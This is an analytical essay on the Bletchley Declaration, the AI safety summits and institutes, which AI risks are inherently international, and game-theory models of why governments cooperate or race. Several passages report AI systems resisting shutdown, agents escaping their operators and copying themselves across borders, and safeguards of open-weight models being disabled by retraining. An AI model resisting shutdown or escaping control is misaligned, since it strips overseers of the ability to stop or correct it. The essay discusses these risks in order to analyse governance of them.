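# Inherently international AI risks and evidence-based cooperation between governments

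## The claim in the Bletchley Declaration and the bodies that act on it

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the first day of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. Much of governments' later joint work on AI safety, such as testing models and commissioning scientific assessments, stems from that meeting.

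The case for cooperation rests mostly on one sentence in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The signatories wrote that many risks arising from AI "are inherently international in nature, and so are best addressed ...".

That statement contains two claims, joined by "and so". The first is about the nature of the risks, and it covers "many" of them, not all. The signatories did not list which. Elsewhere they singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern, but they did not explain which of these dangers a country could handle on its own. The second claim is that international cooperation is the "best" remedy, meaning better than each country acting for itself or a few well-placed countries acting alone.

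A risk could be inherently international without international cooperation being the best way to address it. A danger might reach every country and still be one that a single government could reduce by regulating a company on its own territory. Or cooperation might be right in principle, yet prove so slow, or so easy to cheat on, that national measures did more good. The signatories offered no argument for why the international nature of the risks makes cooperation the best response.

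Two British ministers interpreted the sentence differently on the day, in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, said that AI knows no borders. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that no single country could face down the risks alone. The spread Cleverly described doesn't rule out the national control Donelan was talking about, since imported food also crosses borders and a country can inspect it at the port. Donelan's reading is stricter and therefore more useful. From here on, an inherently international risk means a risk that no state can reduce to a level it accepts by acting alone within its own borders.

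### Who endorsed it, and what they promised

The signatories included the United States, China, India, Japan and the larger European states, as well as Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. Russia is not a signatory. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called it remarkable that China, the EU and the United States had signed anything together when they agreed on little else. The US commerce secretary and China's vice minister of science and technology both called for joint work from the same stage.

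In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directed a programme on AI at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, took the breadth of the list as a sign that governments had more room for agreement than people tend to think. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the real test would be whether they cooperated on the concrete steps that had to follow. Hall and Ray were warier. They suggested that 27 countries (their count) may find it easier to unite around vague, long-term dangers than around disputes over election disinformation or copyright, which affect people now. They also found that few guests outside the government delegations came from poorer countries.

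Their suspicion has some force, because signing required very little of the governments. The declaration binds no one and sets up no body to monitor the signatories. They "resolve" and "encourage", and the policies mentioned are ones that national approaches "could include". The closest it comes to a deadline is the hope of meeting again in 2024. The signatures are good evidence of what these governments were willing to say together, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would do if it had to give something up.

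According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, perhaps once the model reached a certain level of ability. Others wanted governments to test models early in training. The chair listed all of these ideas for later sessions.

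The signatories also kept considerable freedom. In the same paragraph as the sentence on international risks, they wrote that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Two governments could therefore put the same model in different risk classes and impose different duties on its developer, while both acting consistently with the declaration.

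The UK government recorded that many participants thought national rules could work together without being uniform. But someone still has to decide where a common rule is necessary and where it is merely convenient, and the declaration contains no test for that. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked that the next summit, in South Korea, settle which standards must be international and which each government could set for itself.

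### A two-part agenda

The signatories set themselves a two-part agenda for frontier AI, roughly the most advanced models. The first part is to identify risks "of shared concern" and build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them, which governments are to maintain as the models become more capable. To support this, the signatories promised to back an international research network on frontier AI safety.

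The second item is to build "respective risk-based policies" in each country. The signatories said these would include more openness from the companies that develop the models, suitable measures for evaluating the models, tools for safety testing, and enough expertise inside government to use all of these. They would collaborate "as appropriate", and they accepted that their approaches might differ.

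Under the declaration, governments are to build a shared understanding of AI risks, while each country sets its own policies. This arrangement is natural for governments that guard their right to make law, but it connects the understanding to the policies only loosely. The signatories wrote that the agenda would inform action, nationally and internationally. They did not say what finding would oblige anyone to act, or what should happen if two governments interpreted the same finding differently.

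Nearly all the difficulty is in carrying out this agenda. Governments first have to identify which risks are of shared concern and have some reason to think that acting jointly on them is better than acting separately. They need evidence, but evidence about new models is often patchy when a decision is due, so they also need a view on what to do in the meantime. Private companies own the models and have their own reasons for limiting who can inspect them. If a model causes serious harm in one country, someone has to alert the others quickly.

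On the policy side, "respective" rules can differ so much that a developer moves to the country with the weakest ones or has to repeat the same test for every government. Both halves of the agenda are also affected by the rivalry between the United States and China over AI, and by the fact that many signatory governments employ hardly anyone who could test an advanced model.

### Four terms

The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed "today's most advanced models". They also included certain narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. Below, the term has its usual sense, which covers only the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 has long since fallen behind it, but it can still do everything it could do then, including harm. A rule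 written for "the frontier" will therefore stop covering older models unless it also names a fixed level of ability.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is essential to understand the "mechanisms, severity, and likelihood" of the risks from general-purpose AI, in a passage that ASIS, an association of security professionals, has quoted. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people has an expected toll of ten deaths (0.001 × 10,000), the same as an accident that is certain to kill ten. Few governments would treat the two alike, so the expected toll is not enough on its own. The catastrophic harms that the signatories had in mind resemble the first case, but nobody has a long record of past accidents from which to estimate their probability.

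A host state is a country where a frontier developer is based and whose government can regulate it. The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on those who develop frontier AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh extended it to the governments of host states. There are few host states, and most of the governments at Bletchley were discussing firms based in other countries. Seven developers published safety policies just before the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six of them are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

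De-risking policy means public policy that lowers the chance or the severity of harm from AI. Testing a model before release mostly lowers the chance. An off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, which participants at Bletchley also discussed, would limit the severity if something went wrong. The word "de-risking" does not occur in the declaration. In trade policy, it means reducing an economy's dependence on a rival, which is largely unrelated to the sense used here. A government could remove every Chinese or American component from its supply chain without changing the chance of an AI accident.

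### The bodies

Ministers and company executives meet at the summits and issue declarations. The summits have taken place at Bletchley on 1–2 November 2023, in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 and in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026. According to The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations have endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

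Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain launched the first, the AI Safety Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own at about the same time. Both have since been renamed. The British body is now the AI Security Institute. The American one was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as noted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The words "Super Intelligence" reflect an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains, and are not a claim about what the models can do. Because the names change so often,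 "safety institute" below means any such body, whatever its official name.

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members compare methods of measuring what AI models can do and try to agree on good practice. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, AISI, still used the new name, shortened to NAAIMES, in its account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

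The International AI Safety Report summarizes the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. At Bletchley, governments agreed to support the report, then called a "State of the Science" report, and the British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated an adviser for that edition, and the experts who wrote it had the final say over its content.

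The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Each year they are to produce a summary of existing research that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026.

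In the same resolution, the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss cooperation and hear the panel's findings. The first took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, writes that the panel is meant to assemble the evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, would also like the safety institutes' network to be linked to the panel, so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure. The resolution gives neither UN body power to bind states, and it excludes military AI from the remit of both.

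## What makes a risk inherently international

To decide which AI risks belong on an international agenda, governments need a way to sort them, and the usual justification is too loose for that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many society-wide AI risks, "due to their global nature". A few pages later, it states that coalitions are "usually" the best way to address AI risks, which is a weaker claim about a broader set of risks. Neither passage explains how to tell which risks have this global nature.

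On a strict reading of the Bletchley sentence, a risk is inherently international if one competent state, acting only within its own borders, could not reduce its residents' exposure to a level it accepts. If it could, the risk is domestic for that state, however many other states face it too.

### The test and its terms

A competent state has the staff, money and legal powers to regulate AI. If the definition of an inherently international risk did not assume a competent state, almost every AI risk would qualify for a country with no AI regulator, including risks that a few trained inspectors could address.

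A government acting only within its borders can do more than regulate local developers. It can ban a foreign product, set conditions on its sale, block a website, require banks to check transfers or stockpile vaccines. It can't count on a treaty, another country's police or a foreign company that does no business in its territory. Domestic rules achieve more in large markets than in small ones. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes in its textbook how companies sometimes apply EU standards worldwide because maintaining a different version for each market is costly and complicated. The EU can therefore change a foreign developer's conduct with a rule about its own market. If a small country tries the same, the developer may just withdraw the product from that market.

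The accepted level of risk has to account for what a country would give up to protect itself, as well as the harm that would remain. A state could remove most of its exposure to foreign cyberattacks by disconnecting from the internet, but hardly any government would do that. Two governments can therefore disagree about whether the same risk is inherently international without either being wrong. The answer can also change over time, since a better vaccine can allow a country to manage a risk at home that it couldn't before. "Inherently" is therefore a slightly strong word for a property that depends on technology and on what people will tolerate.

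Several kinds of risk look international but fail this test, including risks that occur everywhere but that each country can manage on its own. Hospitals in fifty countries might use software that gives bad medical advice in local languages, but each health ministry can test the software and refuse it. The ministries might save effort by sharing results, but none depends on the others to protect its own patients.

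A harm can also cross a border once and still be within one state's control. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Because the mayor was in Australia and the company in the United States, it was unclear which courts had jurisdiction and whose law applied, and the claim never went ahead. Australia could still reduce this kind of harm on its own, for instance by fining companies that offer chatbots there and don't correct false statements about residents.

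A risk can be large without being inherently international. If a faulty AI system shut down a country's power grid for a week in winter, thousands might die, all of them in that country. Its government could have required manual controls without the agreement of any other country.

### How AI risks cross borders

Remote access is the most common way for AI risks to cross borders. The model stays on the developer's computers, and users in other countries send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. The developer's home state can order it to do these things, but other states can only block the service or set conditions on it.

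Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download the model and run it privately, outside the developer's control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copy, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues explain in the International AI Safety Report, they can't delete copies that people have stored or reposted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that these models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently in different jurisdictions. People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

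The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A state that strictly controls its own developers may therefore gain less than a year before a similar model can be downloaded from elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. That is persuasive for models already in circulation, but less so for unreleased ones. Theft could turn a closed model into something like an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

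AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, can cause harm in a country where nobody is using them, because an agent started in one country can act on a computer in another. The second country can protect that computer, but it may have no authority over the agent's operator or developer. Attackers also have more flaws to exploit. According to the Singapore Consensus, new models have raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. A flaw in widely used software is present in every country that runs it, though defenders everywhere can use the same models to find and patch it.

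Countries also share risks because they depend on the same few AI models. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. Switching suppliers may not help much, since separately developed models can share weaknesses. The UN's scientific panel found that two countries hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, as reported in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Other countries can't easily replace the models they rely on, even if they keep manual back-ups for their hospitals.

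In all these routes, the cause of the harm crosses the border, whereas in a pandemic the harm itself does. Someone could release a pathogen far from where a model helped to design it, and infected people would carry it further. A general loss of control, in which people could no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system, would be similar, because the system could do damage well beyond the country that built it. How likely this is remains disputed. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the UN panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. Such resistance is a warning sign, but a system would have to do far more to escape every government's control.

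### Four reasons to make rules international

A risk that fails the test can still be worth handling jointly, because governments have other reasons to cooperate. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) name four factors that give states an incentive to cooperate. Cross-border externalities are the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people in other states. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. Uneven governance capacity means that some states can oversee AI much better than others. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and technical standards to work together.

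Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas in the governance of data, computing power and models.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of internationalising, according to Dennis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Tracing where images, text or sound came from | Strong |
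| Model evaluations | Testing what models can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of AI failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Setting procedures for developers to follow | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who can obtain AI chips | Lower or mixed |
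| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

The factors partly explain the split. A customer whom one cloud company turns away can rent computing power in another country, so supervision by a single state is easy to avoid. A label that marks an image as AI-made is of little use if platforms abroad can't read it. Many countries use the same models, but few have the staff to test them, and an incident in one country can serve as a warning to the others. Bias does most of its harm where an employer or a public office uses the system, and countries define unfair treatment differently. Chip distribution is an exception, because its result was weaker even though chips are physical goods that constantly cross borders. One possible reason is that a few supplier states can restrict chips without a wide agreement, and have a competitive interest in keeping that power.

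The results measure how much states would gain from acting together, which is different from how little they can do alone. Only externalities directly affect what a state can do alone. If nothing harmful reaches a country from outside, its government can deal with whatever risks remain. Even an externality doesn't by itself make a risk inherently international, since the government may be able to stop the harm at the border or defend against it.

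Regulatory arbitrage matters to the risk only when it creates an externality, meaning harm that reaches the country the developer left. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares regulatory arbitrage to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. The king lost revenue, but his subjects were no less safe. Suppose a country bans a dangerous kind of training and a developer moves next door to do it. If the resulting model never affects the first country, the ban has protected its residents, though the country loses some jobs and tax revenue. If the developer publishes the weights, the ban has failed to protect them, because anyone can then use the model in the first country.

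*AI regulation*, an article on arbitrage and regulatory capture, models the sequence as a simple game. A government regulates companies' local conduct, the companies comply or evade, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. A government that has to extend its rules has found that acting at home was not enough, while one that tolerates the evasion has reached a level it accepts.

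Uneven capacity between states can similarly make a risk inherently international. If one state lacks inspectors, a careless developer there can harm people in other states. A state's own lack of inspectors is also a serious problem, but the condition of competence excludes it.

Interoperability is mostly a convenience. *Position* (2026), which favours common technical standards, points out that developers face uncertainty and repeated assessments when countries put the same system in different risk classes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) adds that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. These are real burdens for companies and customers, but testing a system twice doesn't put anyone at greater risk. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which worked on the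 Dennis paper, calls interoperability essential for "technological leadership", an economic aim. The exception is a safety measure that works only when both sides use it, such as a provenance label or a common format for incident reports.

### Hard cases

A biased hiring tool is not an inherently international risk. The employer and the rejected applicant are usually in the same country, whose government can require an audit, award compensation or ban the tool. This mostly holds even if the bias comes from a foreign model that the tool is built on. The government can't fix that model, but it can forbid employers to use it, and most countries could tolerate going back to human recruiters, whose own biases are also a domestic problem.

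Deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate a real person's face or voice, only partly meets the test for an inherently international risk. Bengio and colleagues list defences that a state can introduce at home, including public education, software that detects synthetic media, and legal liability for those who make or spread it. But the criminals may be abroad. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) identifies weak cross-border tracing and difficult police cooperation as gaps, and points to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, as a model for joint investigations and shared evidence.

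An invented example shows when a government needs help from abroad to manage a risk. Suppose deepfake fraud costs a country $100 million a year, and gangs abroad take $60 million of it. If the police stopped all the domestic fraud and bank checks stopped 80 per cent of the foreign fraud, losses of $12 million would remain (60 × 0.2). A government willing to tolerate losses of $20 million could manage alone, but one that wanted to cut them to $5 million would need help from foreign police.

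The use of an open-weight model to help make a biological weapon is the closest to a clear case of an inherently international risk. No government can recall the model, an attacker could use it in any country, and a contagious pathogen would spread beyond that country. A state can still stockpile vaccines, prepare for quarantine, and require laboratories that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. But domestic screening doesn't stop someone from ordering from a laboratory abroad, which is presumably why the Singapore Consensus calls for global screening. Removing harmful material from training data likewise protects a country only if developers elsewhere do it too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

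The strength of the case depends on how much the models help people make weapons, and on the type of weapon. The Singapore Consensus reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that users can consistently bypass the safeguards. Benchmark scores don't establish whether a novice could make and release a working weapon. A chemical agent doesn't spread from person to person, so a state that controls the ingredients and guards likely targets can do much more on its own than it could against a contagious pathogen.

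Job losses are mostly not an inherently international risk if the risk is defined as hardship, because a government can pay unemployment benefit, fund retraining and tax the firms that gain. If the risk is the loss of the job itself, it can be international. When an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system, it makes that decision outside the Philippines, and no Philippine labour law can reverse it. The Philippine government can soften the consequences if it can afford to. Countries that export office work are therefore more exposed than those whose workers mainly serve local customers.

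An agent that escapes its operator's control can be a domestic or an international problem, depending on how far it has spread. If it is still running on the operator's machines, the operator or the local authorities can switch it off, and the incident is domestic unless the agent has already reached systems abroad. If it has copied itself to rented servers in several countries, each government can clean up its own networks, but none can remove every copy. The Singapore Consensus treats models' growing ability to undermine human control as an early warning of loss of control, so an escape across borders is worth planning for, though it is less certain than ordinary misuse.

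Whether the risk from escaped agents is international also depends on the state. A host state can require its developers to confine and monitor their agents, but other states can only defend themselves against agents that escape. If a single country had all the capable developers, the risk would be domestic for that country and international for everyone else. With two or more host states, each is exposed to the others' mistakes.

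### Whether all AI risk is international by structure

Tran argues that transnational AI risks are "structurally embedded within the system itself" and so don't depend on isolated failures or misuse. On this view, the risks will probably become more frequent and severe as AI spreads. The Bletchley signatories made a much weaker claim.

Companies build many products on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, so an error in one can spread to many applications and persist through each round of adaptation. Tran imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Cloud computing also crosses borders, but a customer can usually identify the provider, the contract and the data centre. With AI, the data, computing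 power, training and final use may all be in different countries. Weak oversight in one state can lead to harm in others, and faulty outputs can enter the training data of later models.

This explains well why AI harms are hard to trace, which matters a great deal for Tran's subject, legal liability. A victim who can't work out which company in which country caused the damage may never receive compensation. But Tran counts a harm as cross-border if its impacts, scale or "causal chains" extend beyond one state. Nearly every AI harm meets that definition, since nearly every AI product has a foreign component. The biased hiring tool would meet it, even though the government where the employer operates can ban the tool on its own.

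The prediction of growing harm is also an inference from how the industry works. Tran describes the paper as conceptual and gives no count of past incidents that could be used to measure a trend. Tran also concedes that when governments respond slowly to an AI incident, the results may be less catastrophic and less urgent than in a pandemic or a financial crisis, which further weakens the general claim.

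The structural argument is strongest where a country cannot protect itself by refusing the product. A country that bans an open-weight model can still be attacked by someone using it abroad. If it keeps a foreign foundation model out of its own banks, it can still lose money when that model fails at foreign banks with which its banks trade.

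## Whether such risks call for cooperation

A country that faces an inherently international risk has an obvious reason to want help from other countries, but they may have no reason to give it. The argument for cooperation that the Bletchley signatories left out has four premises. Harm from AI spills over into other countries. Each state therefore spends too little on safety, because it counts only the harm to itself. An agreement can change what each state has reason to do. And states gain more from the agreement than they give up to reach it and comply with it.

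The first premise holds for a contagious pathogen but barely for a biased hiring tool, so the argument applies to only some AI risks.

### Ten states and a measure that costs 3

An invented example shows how the second premise works. Suppose ten states face the same AI risk, and each can pay 3 for a safety measure that cuts every state's expected loss by 1, including its own. A state that acts alone pays 3 and saves 1, so it loses 2, while the other nine each save 1 without paying. If all ten act, each pays 3 and saves 10, a gain of 7. But a state that stays out while the other nine act pays nothing and saves 9, a gain of 9. Every state can work this out, so none of them acts.

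Economists call this free-riding, and the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all contributed. The measure in the example is a global public good, meaning that protecting one state doesn't reduce the protection of others and nobody can exclude a state from the benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, find the same problem among companies, which pay for safety measures themselves but can't capture most of the benefit.

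The example of ten equal states fits AI poorly, since few states have frontier developers to regulate. If only two of the ten can act and both do, each pays 3 and saves 2, so each loses 1, while each of the other eight gains 2. The ten states together are 14 better off (16 − 2), but the two that act are worse off than if nobody had acted. A promise between those two can't fix this. They need either payment from the other eight or a larger stake of their own.

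If the eight paid each host just over 1, everyone would be better off than before. But each host would still prefer to let the other do the work, unless the eight paid only when both acted. To make each host act regardless of what the other did, the eight would have to offer each host just over 2. Each of the eight would then pay about 0.5 and keep a gain of about 1.5.

If a host's own benefit from its measure is 4 instead of 1, it acts alone for a net gain of 1 and needs no agreement. More generally, the economist Scott Barrett writes in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that when the country that benefits most gains more than the whole cost, someone will probably supply the good, perhaps that country alone. His example is the polio vaccine, which Americans developed for their own use and the rest of the world then used too.

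A large state's own stake in AI safety could well be of this kind. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value people place on their own lives, which implies that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That amount exceeds a year's GDP per head and, spread over twenty years, could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year if the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year even if future generations were given no weight. For the United States that would be more than $310 billion a year, and Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right figure is far above what anyone spends now.

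If Jones is even roughly right, free-riding can't fully explain low spending, because a government that cared only about its own residents would already be spending much more, even without a treaty. Governments may doubt the risk, or doubt that the money would reduce it. They may also fear that a rival will pull ahead while they take precautions, and an agreement could reduce that fear.

Free-riding doesn't always lower total investment in safety either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on one provider's AI model. When the provider invests more in safety, the companies invest less, but they never cut more than the provider has added. For example, a company that wants a combined level of 10 and gets 6 from the provider adds 4. If the provider goes up to 12, the company adds nothing and the total is 12. Competition in this model gives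 companies a reason to outdo each other on safety, but it also shrinks the profits that pay for it. These results offer customers some reassurance. But many of the potential harms fall on third parties, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the International AI Safety Report, and third parties can't reward a careful company by buying from it.

### Barrett's three types of public good

In the example with ten equal states, the contributions add up, but many public goods work differently. Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states, goods that depend on the states that contribute least, and goods that one state or a small group can supply for everyone.

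In the first type, total effort, it doesn't matter where a contribution comes from. The standard example is cutting greenhouse gases. The largest emitters have to take part, small ones can stay out without much effect, and everyone has a reason to free-ride. An AI example is finding and reporting flaws in widely used software. Blomquist and colleagues also put joint standards for safety assessment in this type, and they want broad participation so that developers don't move to countries with lighter rules. Pollution control has the same weakness, because when one group of countries cuts its emissions, its industry's costs rise and some of the polluting production moves elsewhere.

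A weakest-link good is only as strong as the poorest contribution. For example, a disease that survives in one country isn't eradicated. For AI, the clearest case is preventing the publication of a dangerous model's weights. If developers in three countries could build such a model and one country lets its developer publish the weights, the restraint of the other two achieves little. Every state with a capable enough developer therefore has to take part. That may be only a handful of states at first, but the number will grow as such models become cheaper to build.

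The incentives are also different. Suppose the measure in the example works only if all ten states adopt it, and each then saves 10. If the other nine have paid, the tenth gains 7 by paying 3 and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to cheat. But it may still stay out if it doubts that the others will comply. If it thinks each of the other nine is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of one another, the chance that all nine will is about 39 per cent. Its expected saving is then 3.9, so paying 3 is worthwhile. At 85 per cent, the chance falls to 23 per cent and the expected saving to 2.3, so the state does not pay.

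This is a problem of mutual assurance, and it calls for different remedies than free-riding does. Free-riders need a payment or a penalty. If states want to comply but doubt that others will, they need evidence of what the others are doing, and some may also need help to comply themselves. The distinction between the two problems isn't always clear. Barrett notes that even disease eradication becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the last infected country would gain too little from finishing the job.

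Single best efforts are the easiest to organise because one success is enough. As examples, Blomquist and colleagues suggest breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, or in making models more robust. Only the state or company most likely to succeed has to act, but it is unclear who would pay and whether the result would be shared. The developer may not want to share it, because a better method of seeing how a model works inside, for instance, can help its owner build a stronger model as well as a safer one. A government in a technological rivalry could therefore keep the method secret, so that it protects only those who have it.

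### Races between developers and between states

In a safety race, each side gains by being ahead, and careful work takes time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each economy's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a positive number representing the intensity of the rivalry. If that number is 1 and both have a capability of 10, each has a security of zero. If one then pauses for safety work while the other advances to 12, the security of the one that paused falls to −2. In the model, both therefore cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that would hurt both sides.

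*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Once the leading model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk tends to grow as the gap widens. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by abandoning on its own. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. Under pacing, a firm that gets far enough ahead stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

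An agreement would therefore be most useful at intermediate levels of risk. At low risk neither firm would keep to it, and at high risk both would hold back without it. In between, each firm would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, so the agreement only has to provide that assurance, as with a weakest link. Faster safety research and more patient firms make it easier for both to hold back. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its best model for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

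In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. Under some conditions in the model, both states prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Under others, the leading state would rather pause, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are equally advanced.

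In this model, whether governments cooperate depends on how bad each believes a loss of control would be compared with losing the race. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm from a loss of control is rising, but these are weak evidence of how a defence ministry would weigh the two.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner takes nearly everything. In the same model, when firms check on each other's research, the race slows during development but becomes less stable in its final stage. An agreement that holds for years could therefore still fail when one side is close to winning.

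There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play in pairs for at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step a round. Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately, but added to their risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The researchers preregistered a prediction that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups.

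In an exploratory analysis, the 338 players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they fell behind. This fits the assurance models better than a simple prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's choice doesn't depend on the other's. But each player risked only their own setback, so the experiment doesn't test whether people hold back to avoid a shared disaster.

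### What an agreement can change

No world government can make states keep their promises, so the third premise depends on agreements that enforce themselves. In the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett sets two conditions for such agreements. The punishment for cheating must be severe enough to deter it, and the other parties must be better off imposing the punishment than not. Two countries can often meet both conditions. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up the Great Lakes, for example, both know that if one stops, the other will have good reason to stop too.

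The threat to stop cooperating weakens as the group grows, because the many countries still cooperating would hurt themselves by stopping. After the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead without the United States. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer did much better. Its members paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They are now eliminating almost 100 chemicals.

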